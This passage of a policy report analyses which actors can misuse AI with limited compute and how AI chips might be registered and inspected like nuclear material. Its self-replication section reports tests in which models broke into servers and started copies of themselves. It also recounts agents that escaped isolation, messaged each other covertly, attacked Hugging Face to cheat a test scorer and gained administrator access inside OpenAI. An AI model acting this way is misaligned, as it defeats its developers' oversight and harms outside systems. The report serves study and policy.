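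One member of the same network used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. This is a large operation, but ten ordinary cloud machines cost very little compared with a GPU cluster.

Several of these criminals also stole their access to AI. A company that uses a hosted model identifies itself with an API key, a long password that its programs send with each request. Anyone who copies the key can send requests too, and the owner pays for them. The suspected ShinyHunters members used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another group, which spoke Russian, took keys from an AI company's testing system and then attacked about thirty other AI companies in four days. With a stolen key, a group can use frontier chips without buying, smuggling or renting them.

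A stolen key works only until its owner or the provider notices, so a group that relies on one will lose access before it runs short of chips. A group that wants steadier access can run an open-weight model, but it will need a server and the model will be some months old.

Nobody knows how many criminals have switched to open-weight models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* counts 832 accounts that misused Claude, of which 67.3% wrote malicious software and 6.5% got help moving through a network after breaking in. The law firm points out that Anthropic sees only its own models, and that more skilled attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid being watched. The public record probably overstates how much criminals depend on hosted models, because only hosting companies can see and report criminal use.

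### Individuals and small groups

In the spring of 2026, a single politically motivated, French-speaking hacker attacked European parties, news organisations and think tanks for a month, using only stolen API keys. According to Anthropic, the hacker wrote a program that searched publicly posted software packages for exposed keys and switched between them, so that the requests blended in with those of the real owners. With Claude's help, the hacker found a previously unknown weakness in the website software WordPress and used it on at least four sites. Agents also copied about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from another victim, a platform for managing political campaigns.

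One person thus did work that would normally take several. As far as the account shows, the hacktivist had no violent aims, but someone planning to shut down a hospital's computers could use the same methods. In this kind of hacking, an individual probably runs out of time and attention before computing power, because someone still has to choose the targets and decide what to do with the results.

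A violent group that wants a biological or chemical weapon needs materials, a place to work and people who can handle the materials safely. More chips would not supply any of these. A single private copy of a model could answer the group's questions without a provider seeing them.

### An AI system that copies itself

An AI system might also copy itself without anyone's permission. To run the copy, it would have to rent a server with money it had earned or stolen, or break into one.

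The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the skills this would take. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI found no evidence that models tried to copy themselves unprompted. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world.

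Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole process in sequence. They told a model to break into a server, find its passwords, copy a model's files to the server and start the copy. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The rates below leave out attempts in which the model refused the task.

| Model doing the work | Its hardware | Successful attempts |
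|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted by OpenAI | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hosted by Anthropic | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hosted by Anthropic | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The hosted models had no access to their own weights, so they tried to install a Qwen model instead. Opus 4.5 got full control of the target in every attempt that it didn't refuse, but usually failed to get the copied model working. Three months later, Opus 4.6 mostly succeeded. AISI had found installation difficult for 2025 models, but it was much easier for this early 2026 model, at least in a simple setting.

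In another test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India within 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next machine without human help. The model needs only one A100, which rents for one or two dollars an hour.

The test makes it possible to estimate how fast such copies could multiply. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a third of the attempts succeeded, one copy would become a thousand in about a day. Two of the Qwen models succeeded in 6% of attempts when each new copy had to launch the next attack itself. At that rate, reaching a thousand copies would take about five days.

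These estimates assume there are always more servers to break into, which is unrealistic. Air and colleagues gave the model the address of each target, and every target had one easy flaw, no defences and a password stored where the model could find it. Only a small share of publicly reachable computers on the internet have a suitable GPU. The researchers think finding reachable, poorly protected GPU servers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

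The obstacle is larger for a frontier model. A copy with a terabyte of weights needs an eight-chip server, which rents for about $17,000 a month at 2025 prices. The owner of such an expensive server is likely to notice someone else's program using all its computing power. A system might avoid this problem by installing a smaller open-weight model instead, as Opus 4.6 did in the test, but that model would be less capable than the original.

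### The Hugging Face intrusion

A system that stays on its developer's machines doesn't have to find hardware. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a difficult hacking test and meant to isolate them from each other and the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other in a store of software packages, and roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents gained control of several Hugging Face servers. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat it.

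The attack depended on computing power that OpenAI had assigned to the test. More agents joined after OpenAI launched more sets of them on 10 and 11 July. Each agent had a limited budget, and the one that had started the message board passed its work to a fresh agent with more budget left when its own ran low, as Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes. By the morning of 12 July, many of the runs had ended, including those of all the coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because those runs had ended and partly because the agents had found nothing useful there.

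OpenAI discovered the agents' activity only on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The company's supply of computing power therefore limited the attack before the people in charge knew about it. But other agents kept working between 13 and 19 July. They broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The developer's own data centre may be the best place for an AI system to get more computing power.

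The intrusion also shows how much hardware a large attack takes. An eight-chip server can run 100 to 400 agents using Mistral Large 4, so 700 agents would need between two and seven servers at that rate. Renting seven for four days would cost about 16,000 dollars. The cost could be higher for the actual attack, because OpenAI's model may be much larger than Large 4 and the agents that drove the attack reasoned at unusual length. But a successful criminal group could pay even ten times as much. OpenAI expects that open-source models will soon be about as capable as the model used in the attack.

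### Which harms each actor can reach

This table combines what each actor can run with what each harm requires. "Reachable" means that a lack of computing power is unlikely to stop the actor, and "short of chips" means that the actor could do some of the work but less than it would want.

| Actor | Finding a software flaw | Expert advice toward a weapon | Mass intrusion | Surveillance of a population | Military use at scale | Automated AI research |
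|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable, at the expense of other uses | Short of chips | Short of chips |
| Smaller or sanctioned state | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable for tens of millions of people | Short of chips | Very short of chips |
| Company | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable | Can supply the software | Can supply the software | Largest developers only |
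| Criminal group | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable | No access to the messages | Unlikely aim | Out of reach |
| Small group or individual | Reachable | Reachable, but hard to carry out | Reachable on a smaller scale | No access to the messages | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Self-copying AI system | Reachable with one server | Reachable with one server | Done on its developer's hardware | Out of reach | Out of reach | Only in a developer's data centre |

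The first two columns look alike because both kinds of work fit on one server. Anthropic reports that Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had Claude search network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock, and that one of their automated searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, but the students' involvement suggests that a group can do this work without a government's resources.

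The entries for surveillance depend on access to people's messages as well as chips. A state can order telephone companies and internet providers to hand over messages, but a criminal group can't. Criminals can steal large databases, but a stolen database doesn't include what millions of people write after the theft.

In the last two columns, every actor either lacks chips or has no realistic way to use them. A smaller state could run research agents, but it couldn't test their ideas at the scale of a frontier developer. Self-copying systems face the same difficulty, since scattered stolen servers are poorly suited to large training runs.

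### Do small groups lack the expertise?

Someone could accept everything in the table and still doubt that small groups are dangerous, because the groups wouldn't know what to do with a model. On this view, they lack trained hackers and biologists, and a beginner can't use a model to find out which of its mistakes matter. If that is right, the need for expertise protects the public even when the need for chips doesn't.

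Anthropic takes the opposite view for hacking, writing that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. In November 2025 it described a suspected state-sponsored group whose agents carried out attacks largely by themselves, and by September 2026 it had found lone individuals working the same way. Anyone can now download programs that organise agents for this purpose.

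The cases don't fully support such a strong claim. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, and nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without AI. Several were already skilled. The hacktivist could build specialised software, and one of the students had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. These examples show that AI lets a capable person do the work of a team. The evidence that it turns beginners into capable attackers is weaker, though Anthropic reports that the extortionists often didn't understand the networks they had broken into and left the details to the agents.

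In biology, expertise matters more because a person has to do the physical work. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recreating a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9) as those who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports this as almost five times more likely, which overstates the difference. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the success rate.

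Someone with a feasible plan still has to carry it out. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, novices with AI did no better at the core tasks than those without. AISI's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, according to Transformer, but AISI has released few details.

Good advice can matter even to a group with money and staff. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, but the anthrax it grew came from a vaccine strain that is harmless to people. A capable model might have helped the group catch the error. Lack of expertise therefore limits small groups, more so in laboratory work than in computer work, but it is also the limit that better models are most likely to weaken.

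### Do chip limits fall hardest on the strongest states?

With ten times as many chips, China would train larger models, serve more customers and give its army more computing power. A criminal group with ten times as many might attack more companies at once, but it would soon lack people to negotiate the ransoms. A group planning a single attack with a biological weapon would gain almost nothing from the extra chips. Chip limits therefore constrain the strongest of these actors most and the weakest hardly at all.

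Smaller states lose a larger share of what they might want to do than China does. The controls have slowed China by months, but the scarcity of chips keeps most countries from training a frontier model at all, and they have no domestic supplier like Huawei. American policy concentrates on China because a delay of a few months may affect the balance between two great powers, while a small state's exclusion changes that balance very little.

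Chip limits can also affect small groups indirectly, because they depend on models that somebody else trained. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. If a chip shortage delays the next Chinese model by four months, a criminal who wants to download it also waits four months, unless a developer elsewhere releases an equally good one first.

Stolen keys could let criminals skip this delay by giving them access to the frontier model straight away. So far, that seems to have worked only for less capable models. Anthropic says that apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse it found between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The Russian-speaking group that attacked thirty AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. This is Anthropic's account of its own security, and a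 thief who succeeded might not appear in it. If it is accurate, small groups get the most capable models only when someone publishes an equivalent, and the timing of that depends partly on the supply of chips to open-weight developers.

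## Can chips be counted and inspected as nuclear material is?

Nobody can count the copies of a file, so an agency that wanted to keep track of AI would have to count the chips that run it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already do something similar with uranium and plutonium. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all cited the IAEA as a model for overseeing AI.

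### How far the comparison goes

Fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) and AI chips are both physical, hard to make and needed for the end product. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, reject most of the nuclear analogy but accept this part. Uranium ore and silicon are fairly common and easy to buy, but few countries can enrich uranium and few companies can make a leading chip. Fissile material and chips differ in most other ways.

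| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | A few states | A few companies |
| Ordinary uses | Reactor fuel, research | Almost any business that uses computers |
| Loss of value | Hardly any over a human lifetime | Most of it within several years |
| Substitutes | Very few | Older chips, other makers' chips, better software |
| Effect of having a little more | Can be enough for a first bomb | A slightly larger or faster model |
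| How inspectors count it | By weight and chemical analysis, with errors | By serial number |

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is too widely useful to treat like a weapon and that no AI input is as easy to withhold as plutonium. It notes that smugglers have moved large numbers of chips to China and predicts that the few companies that dominate chipmaking will eventually lose their lead. It adds that even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, while the benefits of AI grow gradually with its quality. It would rather model AI governance on bodies that set common standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

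Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear inspectors can treat enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel as a warning sign, because a country can run power reactors without doing either. No similar technical line separates peaceful from harmful AI, because a system that helps chemists design medicines could also help someone design a nerve agent.

Supporters of chip controls can answer some of these objections. The IAEA's main job is to supervise civil use, and a country may run as many reactors as it likes if it accounts for the fuel. Counting chips would likewise leave most owners free to use them. Smuggling is a weak argument against counting, since smugglers succeed partly because nobody checks where a chip goes after its first sale. Although the chipmakers are gradually losing their lead, four years of imperfect controls still seem to have slowed Chinese developers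 by months.

The objection about gradual advantage is harder to answer. The IAEA bases its quantities on physics, because a bomb needs a certain amount of plutonium. No physical law fixes how many chips it takes to train a dangerous model, so governments would have to choose a number and lower it as training comes to require fewer chips. And because no line separates civil from military use, an inspector could establish how many chips a site has and roughly what they are doing, but not whether the owner's purpose is peaceful.

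### How the IAEA keeps count

The IAEA dates from 1957. According to Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), the agency promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and inspects civil plants so that countries without nuclear weapons don't move material into military programmes. These checks are called safeguards.

A country under safeguards first declares its nuclear material and gives the agency information about the design of its plants. Each plant then keeps accounts much as a warehouse does:

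material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The operator measures the closing stock, typically once a year. Inspectors check the books and measure some of the material themselves. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the measured stock almost never matches the books exactly, because every measurement has some error. If a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, up to 80 kilograms could be missing without anyone being sure.

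The IAEA judges how much missing material matters using a unit called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount with which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). The 80 kilograms of doubtful plutonium would therefore be ten significant quantities.

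The agency also has goals for how quickly it should notice a diversion, based on how long a country would need to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Between inspections, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves in and out.

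Safeguards are meant to alert other governments early enough to act if a country takes material, but they don't physically stop it from doing so. The accounts also cover only what a country has declared. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After the programme was discovered, the IAEA's members agreed on an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places at short notice, though each country decides whether to accept it.

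### A register from the factory to the data centre

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate objects that can be counted. If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 registered chips, buys 2,000, sells 500 and scraps 300, it should end the year with 11,200. If inspectors find 11,100, a hundred are missing, and weighing error can't explain the shortfall as it might with plutonium.

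The register would start at the factory. TSMC knows how many AI chips it makes for each designer, and records from memory and packaging suppliers can confirm the number. The designer would then enter each chip's first buyer and destination, and later owners would report every sale or move. An owner could report a working chip as broken and sell it, so the register's operator might require owners to return broken chips or destroy them in front of a witness.

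A register of AI chips would begin with large gaps. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The IAEA faced a similar problem in South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after secretly building six bombs. Inspectors had to work through old production records to judge whether the country had declared all its enriched uranium. For a chip agency, the gaps would matter less over time, because unregistered chips become outdated within years, while plutonium stays usable for generations.

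An American register would also leave out Chinese production, including all of Huawei's chips. The United States could register exports of American-designed chips under its own law alone, but a register of all the world's AI chips would need China's cooperation.

### Finding a chip by the speed of its answer

A register records where a chip should be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to test whether it is there. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which proves its identity. If every message contains a new random number, nobody can send back an old recorded reply. The landmark server measures how long the exchange takes, and since no signal travels faster than light:

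greatest possible distance = speed of light × time for the round trip ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip should be in a data centre nearby. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 12.7 milliseconds, or about 19 through ordinary fibre-optic cable. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is therefore not in China.

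The chip's holder can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is close to the landmark. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, or one building from its neighbour.

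*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimates that a software-only system for verifying where chips are would cost less than a million dollars to set up and maintain for several years. The institute recommends combining location verification with a central register of chips.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that a chip in a crate or a warehouse can't respond to a signal. A smuggler can also keep a chip permanently offline. The agency would then know only that the chip had stopped responding, which also happens when a chip breaks. The institute therefore suggests using signal delay as a first check and following up anything odd with a video tour or a visit. Video is less reliable than a visit because the owner can stage it or generate it with AI.

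A more skilled cheat could extract the secret key from a chip and have another computer, close to the landmark, answer in its place. If someone found a cheap way to do this for thousands of chips, the checks would be much less useful. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law objects that location checks are brittle and untested at scale. It also fears that compulsory security features would make chips easier to attack, and cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s telephone encryption chip with built-in government access. A delay check needs much less access than Clipper provided, since the chip only signs a message and doesn't reveal the user's data. But badly written software on millions of servers could still give hackers a way in.

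### Visiting a large site

Large data centres are few and easy to find, so inspectors could visit them. They would compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register and check whether the electricity use fits the declared number of chips. Sastry and colleagues give a figure of 10.2 kilowatts per eight chips, so a hall with 10,000 declared chips should draw about 13 megawatts before cooling. If it draws 20, the operator may have chips it hasn't declared.

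The size of the sample depends on how many missing chips the inspectors want to be able to detect. For a 95% chance of finding at least one gap:

sample = chips on the register × (1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ chips missing))

| Chips missing from a site of 100,000 | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 |
| 2,600 | 115 |
| 100 | About 3,000 |
| 8 | About 31,000 |

A small team could discover a large diversion in an afternoon. It would have to check almost a third of the site to find that one server of eight chips is missing. Electronic checks can cover every chip, but some servers at a site this big are always broken or switched off, so eight chips that don't respond would not look unusual.

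An operator who knows the date of a visit could borrow chips from another site to replace missing ones, or remove undeclared ones. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, raises this problem with an American bill that provides for "periodic" audits. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by making some visits at random or at very short notice, and chip inspectors could do the same.

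### Are the chips training or serving?

A data centre can use the same chips to answer customers' questions by day and train a model at night. Inspectors enforcing an agreement that limits training but allows inference would need to tell the two apart.

One approach is to make large training runs impractical on most chips. Scher and Thiergart propose allowing fast links only within small groups of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes built-in features that could report how many chips are connected and, if the law requires it, limit the number.

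Inspectors could also monitor power use and network traffic to distinguish training from inference. In ordinary training, thousands of chips pause together at regular intervals to exchange updates, while inference activity rises and falls with customer demand. An operator who knows about the monitoring could disguise a training run by adding artificial work, though this would waste computing power.

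A stricter test is to repeat some of the work. The operator records every request and answer, and the model version that produced it, and gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the record so they can detect any later change. The inspectors choose a few entries at random, run them again on computers they trust and compare the answers. If the answers match, and the recorded work accounts for nearly all of the chips' time, little time is left for secret training. However, operators won't want to show outsiders their customers' data or their weights, and the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

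Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful. In a training run like INTELLECT-2, an inspector who looked at most of the machines would have seen only inference. Inspectors would also have to find out where the model's answers go and whether anyone uses them to change a model.

### What would a significant quantity of chips be?

For training, the counterpart to 8 kilograms of plutonium is the number of chips that could complete a particular run before anyone noticed:

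chips = operations for the run ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds available)

The table assumes 400 trillion sustained operations per second, as in the estimate for Mistral Large 4. The last row is for a run with a thousand times the compute of Covenant-72B, which is roughly as much as xAI used for Grok 4.

| Training run | Operations | Chips for 30 days | Chips for 90 days | Chips for a year |
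|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eighth of Mistral Large 4 | 10²⁴ | 960 | 320 | 80 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 7,700 | 2,600 | 630 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 480,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 |

To prevent a secret copy of the Large 4 run, governments might set the significant quantity at 2,600 H100s and aim to detect a loss within a month or two. These chips would fill 325 servers, cost about 114 million dollars at 2025 prices and draw more than 3 megawatts. That is a lot of equipment to conceal in inventory records, but it is less than half of what prosecutors say the Californian smuggler moved. The estimated 450,000 smuggled chips would be more than 170 significant quantities.

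The number of chips needed depends as much on the length of the training run as on the model. A developer with 630 chips could finish the same run in a year. Inspectors would then have more time to search, but they would be looking for fewer chips.

Running one copy of Large 4 takes a single server with eight H200s, so by that measure the significant quantity would be eight chips. Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, would be about 770 significant quantities by the training measure and 250,000 by the measure for running a copy.

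The number of servers might be manageable, because the IAEA already monitors more than 200,000 significant quantities of nuclear material. But most of that material is in used fuel, which is heavy and dangerously radioactive, and all of it is kept at roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations, whereas eight-chip servers are found in company offices, hospitals and universities. An agency inspecting chips would also have almost no time to react, because whoever held the model's weights could have it running within days, or within hours if the software was ready.

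Compression lowers the number further, to a single desktop computer for the smallest versions. A register would have to include expensive personal computers to cover every machine that can run such a model. Counting chips can therefore help limit who trains large models and who runs a great many copies, but it can't stop someone from running a single copy.

### Compute thresholds in a proposed agreement

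The most detailed plan to apply such numbers is a draft treaty by Scher and three co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

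Mistral Large 4 used about eight times as many operations as the ban would allow. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ operations, would be legal but monitored. The low limit of 16 chips makes sense given how long a hidden cluster would take. At 400 trillion operations per second each, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations but about five years to reach 10²⁴. By comparison, the American rule on remote access lets a Chinese customer rent up to 758 H100s without a licence, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in 38 days.

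Even this strict limit wouldn't stop anyone from running a copy. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, slightly more than Unsloth recommends for Large 4 at 8 bits. The limit would also affect many ordinary businesses, since any company with three eight-chip servers in one cluster would have to register and probably move them.

Better training methods would weaken the ban over time. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 each year, then after about two years a developer could train a model as good as Large 4 without exceeding the limit. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Such research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, because a few people can do it with modest hardware.

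No government has adopted the plan, and it would make sense only to governments that agree with the institute that more capable AI is extremely dangerous. But a government with a more modest aim, such as finding smuggled chips, could use the same register and location checks with a higher threshold.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to making part of this system law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to be able to show where their advanced AI chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives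 told him privately that the company could track its chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account.

By November the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence budget law, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to keep it in the version negotiated with the House, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the whole package, but Congress has done so every year for half a century, so the bill is likely to become law.

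*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) contains the wording that the bill's Republican sponsor proposed in June. Eastland's sources say the final negotiations changed the bill very little. The June text allows several ways to check on chips, including audits at the buyer's site, regular statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks with landmark servers. The Commerce Department would choose among them and could vary the choice by region and by buyer. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), CSET found in September that landmark checks were the cheapest option. The article also describes them as the hardest to evade.

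The June text would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a register of every exported chip's location and current user. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells or ships the chips.

Compared with nuclear safeguards, the bill has large gaps:

| | IAEA safeguards | Chip Security Act (June text) |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | An international agency | The US government and companies |
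| Where | Mainly countries without nuclear weapons | Outside the United States |
| What they check | Quantity, location and use of material | Whether chips have gone to forbidden destinations |
| Unannounced visits | Yes | Not required |
| Large training runs by permitted owners | No counterpart | Not covered |

The department would have a year to issue its final rule. If the bill became law in December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027. The department could require stronger mechanisms later, but those deadlines extend over several more years. The bill doesn't direct the department to require hardware changes or a "kill switch" that would disable a diverted chip. The department could waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage against foreign chipmakers.

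The government would therefore learn that a chip had probably gone to China but couldn't turn the chip off. Foster wants to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before going online. This would make stolen or smuggled chips much less useful, but it would also let whoever issues the licences shut down other countries' data centres. That would give foreign governments good reason to buy chips elsewhere if they could.

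### Nvidia's own tracking

On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips are where they should be.

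The software runs on the customer's server and sends operating data to an Nvidia service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. It works with older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but cannot confirm that they are genuine in this way, so their owners may find it easier to report false data. The system also uses signal delay to judge whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

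Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start, which generations of chips it covers or what will happen to customers who refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). The requirement also leaves out foreign companies that keep Nvidia's chips for their own use. The 100,000 monitored chips are fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. Smugglers are unlikely to install the program, so Nvidia would have to notice which chips never report and refuse to sell more to their buyers.

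Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be checking on its own customers, whereas IAEA inspectors don't sell uranium. Each diversion Nvidia discovers could reduce its future sales and raise questions about past ones. Nvidia is creating a chief compliance officer post that will report to both Huang and the board, and it says customers can use the software to prove their chips' location when American officials audit them. Those audits will be more convincing if the officials can query the chips through their own landmark servers instead of relying on Nvidia's records.

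## Which other nonproliferation tools carry over?

Besides inspections, governments have kept the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine by refusing to sell equipment, trading civilian technology for promises of restraint, guarding material, keeping designs secret, and seizing or destroying what they couldn't stop in other ways. All of these have counterparts in AI. Those that act on machines still work fairly well when models are easy to copy, but controls on information mostly work only until the first copy gets out.

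### Agreements between suppliers

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members, now 48, keep common lists of items they export only on conditions such as IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country, so a buyer refused by one member can't simply go to another. Pakistan still got much of what it needed by buying components separately, including parts too ordinary to appear on any list.

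An agreement on chipmaking equipment needs only a few members, because the most important machines come from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, under heavy American pressure. ASML has still not shipped one there, so Chinese chipmakers have had to manage without EUV for seven years, which probably makes this the most successful AI-related export control so far.

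The three governments were slower to agree on the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use a longer wavelength. The Dutch restricted the better DUV models in 2023. Washington then restricted two simpler ones by itself, citing their American parts. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reports that the Dutch took over licensing for those two models in September 2024. Chinese companies kept buying the models that the rules still allowed. According to IO+, they bought more than 13 billion dollars' worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. It also reports that more than 300 now run in Chinese factories, including those of SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips.

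A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, the MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions. If they refused, Washington could claim authority over any foreign machine that contains American technology. The bill would also end the servicing of machines already in China. Ending service may matter more than blocking new sales, because the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Critics say Chinese engineers might respond by taking the machines apart and learning to copy them.

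The Dutch government rejected the bill in November. ASML's finance chief has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15%, and China now threatens heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. The costs of a supplier agreement would therefore be much more uneven than in the nuclear case, with most falling on one company in one small country. The bill's prospects may improve in 2027. Chuck Schumer, one of its sponsors, leads the Senate Democrats, who won a majority in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Congress would have to start again with a new bill.

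An agreement among suppliers to restrict exports of lithography machines still works when models are easy to copy, because the machines can't be downloaded. It limits how many chips a country can make in future years, but not what people can do with the chips and files they already have.

### Access in return for restraint

President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 that countries with nuclear technology share its peaceful uses, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology. This bargain gave many governments a reason to accept inspections. But sharing the technology also meant training scientists and supplying reactors that some countries later used for weapons research, and the suppliers could not take that knowledge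 back.

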